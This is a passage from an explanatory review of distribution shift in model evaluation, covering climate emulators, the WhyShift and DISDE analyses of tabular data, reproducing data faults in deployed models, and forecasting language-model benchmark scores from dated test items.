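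The third withheld scenario, SSP5-8.5, has more carbon dioxide than any training scenario, but only from 2081. Clyne and colleagues report that the emulator followed the global warming trend closely to 2100 and was least accurate in the Arctic. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes a warm drift of about 2 °C by 2100 in the same emulator, but this was probably an earlier version, because the paper also describes a training method that Clyne and colleagues tried and abandoned.

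The difficulty of a test depends on which scenarios the evaluator withholds. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) trains on SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 and tests on two scenarios between them, so its emulator only has to interpolate. According to the paper, the emulator should not be expected to have skill outside the training range. Evaluators can also design the training scenario. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) adjusts an emissions trajectory step by step until an emulator trained on it reproduces a chosen target scenario as well as possible.

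A much harsher split withholds every future scenario from training. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators only on simulations of 1850–2014. Under SSP5-8.5, precipitation error rose by 4 to 8 percent. Temperature error rose by up to 8 percent in ClimaX, the most accurate emulator, and fell slightly in the other two.

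These changes look small, but the researchers acknowledge that the errors were already high, between 0.8 and 1.1 on a scale where good emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. As with Naive, an emulator that has learned little can't lose much accuracy. The percentages also compare different periods without correcting for how hard each is to predict, so the temperature error may have fallen only because strong, steady warming is easy to predict.

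### When the withheld part lacks the change that matters

The seasonal test assumes that summer differs from winter in the same ways that the future differs from the present. Summer is warmer and more humid, but the concentration of carbon dioxide is almost the same. Suppose one of an emulator's outputs should rise by 2 units for every degree of warming and by 4 units for every doubling of carbon dioxide, but the emulator has learned only the effect of temperature. If summer is 20 degrees warmer, the emulator correctly predicts a rise of 40 units, and its relative-error ratio is 1. In a climate with twice the carbon dioxide, all its predictions of that output are 4 units too low.

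This could happen with the ClimSim emulators. Their inputs in the seasonal tests include ozone, methane and nitrous oxide but not carbon dioxide, so they can't respond to it. If carbon dioxide changes the correct output for the same recorded inputs, climate change is a Y|X-shift for these emulators, even though the laws of physics stay the same. Navarro, Wolf and colleagues expect climate change to alter P(Y | X) as well as P(X). A purely seasonal test can't reveal this kind of failure.

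Summer and winter also differ in ways that the present and future climates won't. The midday sun is much higher in summer than in winter, but greenhouse gases don't change the sun's height. An emulator could do badly in the seasonal test because of the unfamiliar sunlight and still work well in a warmer climate.

Withheld emissions scenarios do include more carbon dioxide, but they can hide a related problem. In the SSPs, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide mostly rise together, so an emulator can't learn from the data how much warming each gas causes. When Clyne and colleagues set nitrous oxide back to its pre-industrial level, their emulator predicted 2.0 °C of cooling by 2100, compared with an expected 0.2 °C or so. The error does little harm in a scenario where both gases follow the usual pattern, but it would matter for a policy that cut only one of them.

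The same emulator also failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight. In the physical model, the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming for decades, but the emulator came within 1 °C of its final temperature in the first five years. A version trained with a different objective warmed gradually, as it should, but not by enough. Good results on the three withheld scenarios had not revealed this difference, because carbon dioxide changes gradually in all three.

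*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in earlier versions of ACE, the team's own emulator. One version predicted that land would cool if the sea surface became 4 °C warmer. Another jumped almost immediately to its final state after carbon dioxide quadrupled. In the training data, sea temperature and carbon dioxide had always risen together.

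Dividing the data differently could not have fixed this, because the missing combinations weren't in the data. Clark and colleagues therefore ran nine new five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. They report that an emulator trained partly on these simulations was accurate in both situations where the earlier versions had failed, with about 25 percent less training data than either of those versions.

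The driving data have a simpler version of the problem. On the Environments axis, the networks train on complex city streets and are tested on mostly straight roads with few junctions. This is a reasonable test for a company expanding from cities to motorways. A company moving from motorways into cities needs the opposite test, which would require only a new splitting function. But if that company expects electric scooters to fill the streets and its recordings contain hardly any, it has no recordings of scooter-filled streets to withhold for testing.

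## Comparing assumed shifts with shifts that occurred

The company that expects scooters has named the change it is worried about, but evaluators rarely learn whether such a guess was right. The check of the sepsis model at Hospital B covered only one model and one change, while census and traffic records allow many more checks. For example, an evaluator can train a model on one state's residents, test it on another's, and work out what kind of change made it perform worse.

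In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared assumed shifts with shifts that occurred in five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a taxi ride lasts more than half an hour and whether a road accident is severe. The researchers tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and named the benchmark WhyShift.

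The researchers suspected that existing benchmarks for such tables contained mostly X-shifts. To check, they took five popular benchmarks and, in each, trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They then calculated the relative regret, which is the climate researchers' relative-error ratio minus one. If the model errs on 22 percent of cases in the smallest group and the best model for that group errs on 20 percent, the regret is 10 percent. The regret was small in all five benchmarks, so what the model had learned about one group was largely valid for the other. For their own benchmark, the researchers chose seven pairs of settings that cover a wide range of Y|X-shifts.

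### Dividing a loss of accuracy into parts

Liu and colleagues used DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to find out how much of a fall in accuracy comes from each kind of shift. The method, from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), requires some cases with known answers from both settings.

An evaluator can only compare the relation between inputs and answers on inputs that occur in both settings. DISDE therefore uses a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the old setting P and the new setting Q, its frequency under S is proportional to

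p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the old setting and R_Q(x) its average loss on the same input in the new one. The total change in loss is then

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Only the relation changes in the middle bracket, so this is the part due to Y|X-shift. The outer brackets together are the part due to X-shift, because only the inputs change in each.

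Suppose the December rush and the fraud wave occur in the same month. Under S, 18 percent of the messages the spam filter receives are parcel notices.

| Mix of messages | Fraud among parcel notices | Filter's error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (10% parcel notices) | 5% | 1.4% | |
| Shared (18%) | 5% | 1.7% | +0.3 (X) |
| Shared (18%) | 40% | 8.1% | +6.4 (Y\|X) |
| New (40%) | 40% | 16.6% | +8.5 (X) |

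DISDE attributes 42 percent of the increase to Y|X-shift. But the extra parcel notices contribute to the increase mostly because so many are now fraudulent, and any method has to assign this joint effect to one shift or the other. Y|X-shift would account for 23 percent of the increase if the evaluator made the comparison on the old mix of messages instead of the shared one, and 92 percent on the new mix. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable choices of S led to similar qualitative conclusions in their experiments, but a share close to 50 percent could easily fall above or below it depending on the choice of S.

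With dozens of variables, nobody knows p and q, so the evaluator trains a classifier to predict from the inputs alone which setting a case came from. Each case's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the other setting. An old parcel notice gets a weight of 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8, and any other old message gets 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4. No weight exceeds 1, so a few unusual cases can't dominate the estimate unless the settings hardly overlap. A Portuguese message gets a weight of zero because it has no counterpart in the old mail, and DISDE counts errors on such messages as X-shift.

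Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had created. They trained a model to predict employment using only people aged up to 25, then applied it to the general population. DISDE correctly attributed most of the fall in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

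### How often the relation changed

The seven pairs in WhyShift gave these results:

| Task | Old and new setting | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
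| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last pair by resampling, to have a clear example of an X-shift. The other six are natural.

Liu and colleagues found that Y|X-shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2 percent of all pairs with a fall of more than 8 points, and for over 60 percent of the fall in 70.2 percent of them. In their introduction, they instead attribute 80 percent of the pairs "primarily" to Y|X-shift, but they don't define "primarily", so the 87.2 percent figure is more useful. However, in 17 percent of the pairs, Y|X-shift accounted for between 50 and 60 percent of the fall, and a different shared distribution might bring that share below half.

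The number of pairs is also unclear. The paper gives it as 169, but that is also the total number of possible targets in the six natural settings (50 + 50 + 3 + 50 + 13 + 3), including New York in 2017, where accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. The reported 87.2 percent is also impossible with 169 pairs, because 147 pairs would be 87.0 percent and 148 would be 87.6 percent. Both reported percentages would fit a total of 47 pairs (41 of 47 and 33 of 47), so the finding may come from far fewer than 169.

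*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) was first posted in 2023 under a different title. Its latest revision, from August 2025, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. The abstract calls Y|X-shifts the most prevalent kind but gives no percentage.

The main problem for an evaluator preparing for the future is that 166 of the 169 possible pairs compare different places. The other three compare different years in the same place, and Liu and colleagues found prominent X-shifts only in these. On the public insurance task, Y|X-shift caused 62 percent of the fall in performance between Nebraska and Louisiana but 13 percent of the fall between 2010 and 2017 in New York. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a company entering a new market than for one that stays where it is.

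The R² values in the last column of the table help show why the kind of shift matters. R² measures how well a straight line predicts a configuration's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the old one, with 1 for a perfect fit. Earlier research had found a nearly straight line for many models, in which case the best model on an ordinary benchmark split would also be the best in the new setting. The fit was good for the two pairs in which X-shift dominated and worse for the rest. But it did not steadily worsen as the share of Y|X-shift rose, since the taxi data had a share of 100 percent and a better fit than the accident data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), however, reports a linear trend across a different collection of tabular datasets.

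Some of the 22 methods use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to have a low worst-case loss over a chosen robustness set. The rankings of these methods varied greatly from pair to pair, although they should have had an advantage if the assumed sets resembled the real shifts. The methods improved markedly when the researchers used labelled data from the new setting to choose their configuration. In the later version, Wang and colleagues find that such methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its settings matter more than the set or its radius. These results suggest that a set chosen without any knowledge of the new setting is unlikely to match it. They concern training, so they don't show that the same sets are useless for testing.

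### Puerto Rico and the missing variable

The income data have nine input variables, including age, education, occupation and working hours. When Liu and colleagues applied a model trained on 20,000 Californians to Puerto Rico, Y|X-shift caused 89 percent of the 10.3-point fall. People with the same nine values had different chances of earning more than $50,000 in the two places.

To identify these people, the researchers fitted one model to each place on the shared distribution. They used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the models' predictions differed most. These were mostly graduates who worked full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from this group to the training data helped more than adding 250 chosen at random.

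Such jobs require a lot of communication, so the researchers suspected that language was a factor. They added one variable from the census survey, how well a person speaks English. The fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose by about 8 points to 79.7 percent. All 22 methods did better with the new variable.

An invented example shows how one missing variable can do this. Suppose that among full-time managers with a degree, 70 percent of those who speak English well earn more than $50,000, while 30 percent of the others do. These rates are the same in both places, but far fewer managers in Puerto Rico speak English well:

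| | Speak English well | Earn over $50,000 | Errors without the language variable | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 90% | 66% | 34% | 30% |
| Puerto Rico | 20% | 38% | 62% | 30% |

Adding the language variable turns a Y|X-shift into an X-shift. Without it, the Californian model predicts a high income for every manager and is wrong about most of them in Puerto Rico. When the variable is included, the model predicts a high income only for good English speakers and is equally accurate in both places.

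A robustness set can therefore miss the main change when a variable is missing from the data. If a set varied only the mix of the nine recorded variables, it could include Puerto Rico's exact mix and the predicted fall would still be only about 1 point. A wide enough set might have a worst-case loss as high as the real loss, but the errors would be on different people, and the developer would look for the wrong remedy. In New York, by contrast, X-shift caused about 5.6 of the 6.4 points, so a set based on the recorded variables could have captured most of the fall.

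Once the records include language, the evaluator can give the share of fluent speakers its own parameter and limit, as in the parametric sets for test ordering. Reweighting also works then if the Californian data contain enough managers who speak little English.

Cai and colleagues showed the same effect in a case where they knew the cause. They left education out of a model that predicts employment, trained it on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland, and they used DISDE to attribute much of the drop to Y|X-shift. A model that included education was 70 percent accurate in Maryland.

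The cause in Puerto Rico is less certain. A model can learn from Californians that people who speak little English tend to earn less, and then predict low incomes for most Puerto Ricans. That would improve its accuracy even if the real reason for those low incomes were lower local wages. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing variable may be one cause, and describe the case study as a heuristic illustration.

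The researchers also tried the language variable on a model moved from California to South Dakota, where it did not significantly improve the results. An evaluator therefore can't just add every variable that has helped elsewhere. The researchers identified the language variable only once they had labelled data from Puerto Rico, and an evaluator preparing for an unknown market would not have such data.

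### Why images and text may be different

Liu and colleagues suggest that Y|X-shifts are less common in images and text because the input usually contains most of what a person needs to give the right answer. People can tell that a photograph shows a dog by looking at it, and they would give the same answer in another country. A row in a table, however, leaves out much of what determines the answer. For example, a patient's record may not include the habits and living conditions that affect the risk of a disease.

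This is a conjecture, since WhyShift contains no images or text. The researchers make an exception for data with many labelling errors. Other exceptions would be the postal sevens cut down to a single stroke and the fraud wave in the spam example, where the words of a copied courier notice don't show who sent it. The argument is therefore convincing for naming an object in a picture, but less convincing for questions about facts outside the input, such as a sender's intentions.

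A model can also discard information in its input. Cai and colleagues studied classifiers that identify land use from satellite images, training them on images from before 2013 and testing them on images from 2016 onwards. One training method, DANN, assumes an X-shift and tries to make the network's internal features look the same in both periods. When the researchers applied DISDE to those features instead of the raw images, they found that DANN had reduced the loss from changes in the features but increased the loss from changes in the relation between features and answers. On the later images, DANN did no better overall than ordinary training.

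### Reproducing changes in a deployed model

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a deployed model whose accuracy fell substantially when an X-shift and a Y|X-shift occurred together. Its developers could still keep updating it with new data, but new data is often unavailable.

Even evaluators with access may get the correct answers late. For example, a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave has to wait to find out who left. Until then, it can see that the inputs have changed, but not how much harm the change has done. Leest and colleagues estimate the harm using older cases with known answers, but to do this, the evaluator first has to know whether the subscribers changed or the software recorded them incorrectly.

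Suppose the average number of songs played falls by half. If people are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But if the software fails to match half of the subscribers to their listening history and records zero songs for them, those people are as likely to stay as before. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of departures it catches. The table gives the average error of each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1:

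| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software loses listening records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs old cases with new ones and keeps the old answers, so it assumes that only the recorded values changed. Each method was accurate when its assumption was true, but both did worse than assuming no change when the population and the recorded values changed together.

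Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the causes separately. Software logs can show, for example, that matching failed for 30 percent of subscribers. The evaluator erases the same fields for a random 30 percent of the old cases and fills them in as the live system would, then reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, the evaluator runs the model on the altered cases and compares its predictions with the known answers. The method covers six kinds of fault, including outdated summaries, delayed events and changed conversion rules.

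The researchers tested it on the twelve public datasets from TableShift, the subscriber data, taxi trips and loan defaults. The population differences were real, but they added the faults themselves. For faults that caused missing data, the average errors in estimating the model's accuracy were as follows, in percentage points:

| Estimate | TableShift data | Subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
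| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweighting on all inputs | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproduce the faults only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce faults and population change | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both was also best for the other faults and measures, with a few exceptions. For example, when data were missing, assuming no change gave a smaller error for the F1 score on loan defaults.

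The method can also estimate how much the model would improve if an engineer repaired one fault. Taking the current population into account reduced the average error of this estimate for every dataset, type of fault and measure. In a simulated twelve-week run on the subscriber data, the most conspicuous fault was not always the most harmful. In week 6, matching failed for many subscribers, but repairing a changed payment code would have improved the model more than repairing the matching.

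These tests were easier than real incidents because the researchers knew which faults they had added. When four faults occurred at once and the method could identify only some of them, its estimates were less accurate but still useful.

Reweighting missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. The added faults didn't cause the fall, and the cause is unknown. Reweighting assumes that subscribers with the same recorded habits leave at the same rate as before, so it can't reproduce a change in that rate. An evaluator could discover such a change only after learning which subscribers had left, which took 37 days in this case.

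### Revising a robustness set

Once the answers are in, the evaluator can compare what happened with what the robustness set predicted. For the spam filter, suppose the owner had allowed parcel notices to reach 50 percent of the mail, with a predicted error rate of at most 3 percent. In the month with both the December rush and the fraud wave, their share is 40 percent and the error rate is 16.6 percent. Raising the limit on their share wouldn't help, because the formula gives an error rate of only 5 percent even if every message is a parcel notice. The formula needs a second parameter, f, for the fraudulent share of parcel notices. If m is their share of all mail, the error rate is

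m × f + (1 − m) × 1%

Other records call for other revisions:

| What the evaluator finds | What to change in the set |
|---|---|
| A variable went past its limit, and the loss was about as predicted | Raise the limit |
| All variables stayed within their limits, but the loss was much higher than predicted | Look for an omitted variable, or add a parameter for the relation between inputs and answers |
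| Many new inputs have no counterpart in the old data | Collect or simulate more of them |
| The software recorded the inputs incorrectly | Repair it, and add the fault as a parameter if it could recur |

DISDE can help distinguish the first three cases, and software logs can identify the fourth. The evaluator should rule out a software fault before running DISDE, because lost listening records also change the relation between recorded inputs and answers, so they would look like a Y|X-shift.

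An evaluator can include a change without knowing its cause. For the subscriber model, a new parameter could raise the rate at which people with the same recorded habits leave, up to a provisional limit of double. The next set would then include a change like that of week 8, even if nobody learns why those subscribers left.

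## Forecasting language model performance from dated test data

If the test items have dates, an evaluator can forecast a model's performance without working out what could change, which revising a robustness set requires. The evaluator scores the model separately on each month or year of items and uses those scores to predict the next one. Thomas and colleagues recommend this for language models. It works only if text and tasks change gradually enough for recent scores to be a guide to later ones.

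### Drift in web text

Language models learn mostly from web pages gathered over many years. Thomas and colleagues examined three public collections of such pages, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech both moved further from their 2013 state almost every year. The researchers also used a model to convert each document into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then averaged these lists for each year. Within a single collection, the average moved by about the distance between the DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC averages in 2013.

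Some of this drift comes from how the pages were collected. The sharpest change was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, began crawling many more sites. The number of sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. The estimated share of AI-written text rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, in the two collections that cover those years. Most of the other trends had started long before then.

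To find out whether the drift affects models, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, then tested it on the other years. They measured the excess loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Like the climate researchers' relative-error ratio, excess loss corrects for how difficult the test year is. It was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years. It was also larger when a model trained on older text had to predict newer text, as models in use always do, than the other way round. This is probably because pages from 2020 still discuss the events of 2015, but not the reverse.

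*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured the size of this effect by training pairs of models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included part of the test period, 2018 and 2019. The first model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each point, was 6 to 16 percent higher, depending on the dataset. The gap widened over the two years, faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

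### Three forecasts from the same scores

A model's scores can rise or fall as the test items get newer. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, scores were lower for more recent years on a task about scientific citations and higher for more recent years on questions about the news. In both cases, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's.

Suppose a model sorts patents by subject and gets 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 percent right on the patents of five successive years. There are several ways to predict its score on next year's patents:

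- The average of all past scores gives 64 percent. A benchmark that pools items from many years into one score makes this forecast implicitly.
- The latest score gives 68 percent. Forecasters call this method persistence.
- A straight line through the scores gives 70 percent.

If the improvement continues, the true score will be 70 percent. The average would then be 6 points too low, the latest score would be 2 points too low, and the trend would be exactly right.

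Thomas and colleagues compared such forecasts on 12 datasets with dated items, including patents, court cases, biomedical questions and software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Six of these can also reason at length before answering, and the researchers counted that mode as a separate model, for a total of 19. They predicted scores for the next year or month using only scores from earlier periods. They repeated the monthly comparison with published LiveCodeBench results for 28 models.

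The table gives the average size of the forecast errors, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Forecast | Yearly, 12 datasets | Monthly, 10 datasets | Monthly, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.8 |

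Exponential smoothing averages past scores, giving less weight to older ones. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the error by about a third for yearly forecasts, a fifth for monthly ones and 45.1 percent on LiveCodeBench. The reduction was about a point or less on the 12 datasets, but 7 points on LiveCodeBench, enough to change most people's opinion of a model. Scores on LiveCodeBench also quickly became less useful for forecasting as they aged. After the researchers merged related models, a score from the previous month differed from the next one by 8.2 points on average, and a score from a year earlier by 18.7.

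The average also does badly at predicting quantities other than test scores. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting methods on activity in 400 software projects. The forecasts are made before the outcomes exist, so no method can have seen the answers. In the first results, up to February 2026, the historical average had the worst average rank for single-value forecasts and the third worst for forecasts of a range of outcomes.

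Chronos-2 had the lowest error on the 12 datasets, but it beat exponential smoothing by at most 0.15 points, so an evaluator who prefers the simpler method loses very little accuracy. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 leads on fixed forecasting tests but is among the least stable of comparable networks on newly arriving data.

### How much history to use

The latest score did well on yearly data but was worse than the other time-aware methods on the monthly data from the main datasets. Noise probably explains part of this. If a dataset has 10,000 items a year and a model gets half of them right, the yearly score has a standard error of 0.5 points. A monthly score, based on about 830 items, has a standard error of 1.7 points. Averaging several months reduces the noise but includes scores from older conditions.

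Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Suppose there is one measurement per period and the true average loss changes by at most Δ from one period to the next. Ignoring constants, the error of an average over the last k periods is at most about

(k − 1) × Δ + √(1/k)

The first term is the harm from old data and the second is the noise. The best k is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if conditions change eight times as fast, the evaluator should use a quarter as much history.

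Nobody knows Δ in advance, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. Their algorithm compares the average over a long window with the averages over shorter ones. If these averages differ by more than noise can explain, conditions have probably changed, and the algorithm penalises the long window.

They tested this by using recent data to choose between competing estimates. The weekly share of machine-learning papers about deep learning drifted slowly, and choosing using only the last week of data gave about four times as much excess error as using the last 64 weeks. Apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly, and windows of 64 months or more were clearly worse than windows of 16 months or less. The algorithm came close to the best fixed window on the apartment data. On the paper data, it did much better than the one-week window but worse than the 64-week window.

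### Choosing between models

Evaluators often want to know which model to use rather than exactly how well each will do. Thomas and colleagues therefore selected the model with the highest forecast from a shortlist and checked whether it performed best in the next period. They also measured regret, the number of points by which the selected model fell short of the best one.

For yearly forecasts, choosing models by the latest score or by Chronos-2 identified the best model more often than choosing by the average. Both methods also roughly halved the share of choices with a regret of more than 2 points. The average did worst on classifying scientific papers into 172 subjects by title. It favored Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years, although Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode was best in 10 of them. Llama had done better on the older papers, which kept its average high.

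The researchers found a similar effect when they chose between models trained on all available web text and models trained on only the last five years of it. The most recent yearly test identified the better model in 97 percent of cases. On FineWeb text, a five-year-old test did so in 51 percent of cases, which is about chance. On medical and scientific papers, however, old tests remained nearly as useful as new ones.

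For monthly forecasts, the latest score selected worse models than the average did, even though its forecasts were more accurate. This is possible because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change their order. Suppose model A will score 65 and model B will score 63:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average error | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 5 points | A, correctly |
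| 64 | 64.5 | 1.25 points | B, wrongly |

Thomas and colleagues split each forecast error into the part shared by all 19 models and the part specific to one model. Without the shared part, the latest score's monthly advantage over the average fell from 19.8 to 3.3 percent. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3 percent and improved monthly selection.

An evaluator who only wants to choose between two models can forecast the difference between their scores without forecasting the changes they share. Han and colleagues use this difference to estimate which of two models is currently better. They apply their window to the difference in loss on each item, so the effect of a month of unusually easy questions largely cancels out.

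### When conditions change suddenly

All these forecasts assume that the next period will resemble the past in some way. Suppose the patent office reorganises its categories in year 6 and the model's score falls to 50 percent. The table shows each forecast, with its error in brackets:

| What happens | True score | Average | Latest score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6, no reorganisation | 70 | 64 (6) | 68 (2) | 70 (0) |
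| Year 6, reorganisation | 50 | 64 (14) | 68 (18) | 70 (20) |
| Year 7, new categories stay | 52 | 61.7 (9.7) | 50 (2) | 58.7 (6.7) |
| Year 7, old categories return | 72 | 61.7 (10.3) | 50 (22) | 58.7 (13.3) |

No method predicts the fall. The straight line does worst because it projects further improvement, and the average does best only because the model's early scores happened to be low. If the change is permanent, forecasts based on the latest score adjust at once, while the average and the straight line still include five years of scores from the old categories. If the change is temporary, forecasts based on the latest score are wrong both when performance falls and when it recovers.

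Some distribution shifts are temporary. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked a model that predicts how much processing power and memory computers will need. The model's accuracy was mostly steady, but on one machine the error rose sharply in the first weeks and later fell, apparently because the machine's workload changed and then returned to normal.

New words cause sudden changes in language. Lazaridou and colleagues give the example of "COVID-19", which never occurred before late 2019 and then became a subject that language systems had to handle. In their test data, perplexity was 110 on words that were new or had suddenly become common, compared with 22 on all words. Scores from 2018 could have shown that new words are a problem, but could not have predicted that a pandemic would introduce a new word.

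Extrapolating from a model's parameters hasn't worked well either. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) took models trained on successive periods and extrapolated their parameters to the next period, on tasks that included news summaries, satellite images and yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat using the latest model. The best extrapolation step was sometimes negative, back towards the older parameters. The researchers conclude that without strong assumptions about how the data change, "the future can be arbitrarily different".

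### Scores from before the training cutoff

A language model's scores can change abruptly at its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The model may have read about test items from before the cutoff, or even memorised their answers, but the new events and documents that users ask about come from after it.

Four of the 12 datasets in the main experiment by Thomas and colleagues end in 2022 or earlier, but the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the "future" years in those datasets had already passed when the models were released. The results are therefore good evidence that a model scores similarly on items from neighbouring years, but less direct evidence about items written after its training. LiveCodeBench provides a better test. When the researchers restricted both the history and the forecast to months after each model's cutoff, using the latest score as the forecast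 still gave a 39 percent lower error than using the average.

A fall in scores after the cutoff is also hard to interpret. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) distinguish between skill, recency (legitimate knowledge of events shortly before the cutoff) and leakage (knowledge of the answers). Evaluators usually suspect leakage if a model does better on older questions. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions whose answers were all decided after the models' cutoffs, so leakage was impossible. Four models still did better on the older questions by enough to fail this check. Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators can't separate the three components using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

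Even a little leakage can distort a score. Suppose a model without leakage would give an event a 60 percent chance. If the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. If a partly memorized news report moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80 percent, the squared error falls by 75 percent, to 0.2² = 0.04.

The cause matters for a forecast because the effect of recency fades gradually, while leakage stops at the cutoff. To tell them apart, Zhang and Stadie look for a jump exactly at the cutoff or compare the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. An evaluator can also leave out all scores from before the cutoff, but a new model may then have only a few months of scores left.

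Old answer keys can also distort the history. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes factual questions whose correct answers have changed since the benchmark appeared. A model loses points for giving the current answers, so more up-to-date knowledge can lower its score.

### Forecasts and specified shifts

The main advantage of a forecast is that it can be checked against later data. If the spam filter's owner predicts an error rate of 1.4 percent for March, the owner will know in April how far off that was. After a few years, the owner will have a record of how reliable such forecasts are. But the record covers only the kinds of change that have already happened and only the horizon of the forecasts. Thomas and colleagues looked one year or one month ahead, so their results provide little information about a model that has to work for five years.

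A parametrised set can include a fraud wave before one has occurred, because the evaluator only has to specify a higher fraud rate. But the set doesn't show how likely the wave is. The owner can add a probability, which needs separate evidence. With a 5 percent chance of a wave in any month, the expected error rate is 0.95 × 1.4% + 0.05 × 4.9% = 1.6%.

The parameters also suggest possible causes for the owner to check. Suppose the filter's error rate is 1.2 points higher than forecast. The share of parcel notices may have risen by 30 points, or the fraudulent share of those notices may have risen by 12 points. Either change could explain the error rate, but only the second requires a filter that recognises fraud better.

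Past forecast errors could also help set the range of a parameter. This is an inference from the two approaches, and Thomas and colleagues did not test it, but it resembles the use of forecast errors to set a radius described earlier. In related work, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) uses results from at most 10 to 20 past periods to predict a probability distribution for a model's future performance instead of a single figure. The method uses the uncertainty to decide when retraining is worth its cost, and it did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

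Suppose the spam filter's owner has predicted the December share of parcel notices for nine years, and the true share has always been between 6 points below and 9 points above the prediction. This year's prediction is 42 percent, so the range is 36 to 51 percent. If this year's error is equally likely to hold any rank among all ten errors, the chances that the share will be above 51 percent or below 36 percent are 1 in 10 each. If the fraud rate doesn't change, the filter's error rate is 1% + 4% × the share, which gives a range of 2.44 to 3.04 percent. The upper end is just above the 3 percent that the owner tolerates.

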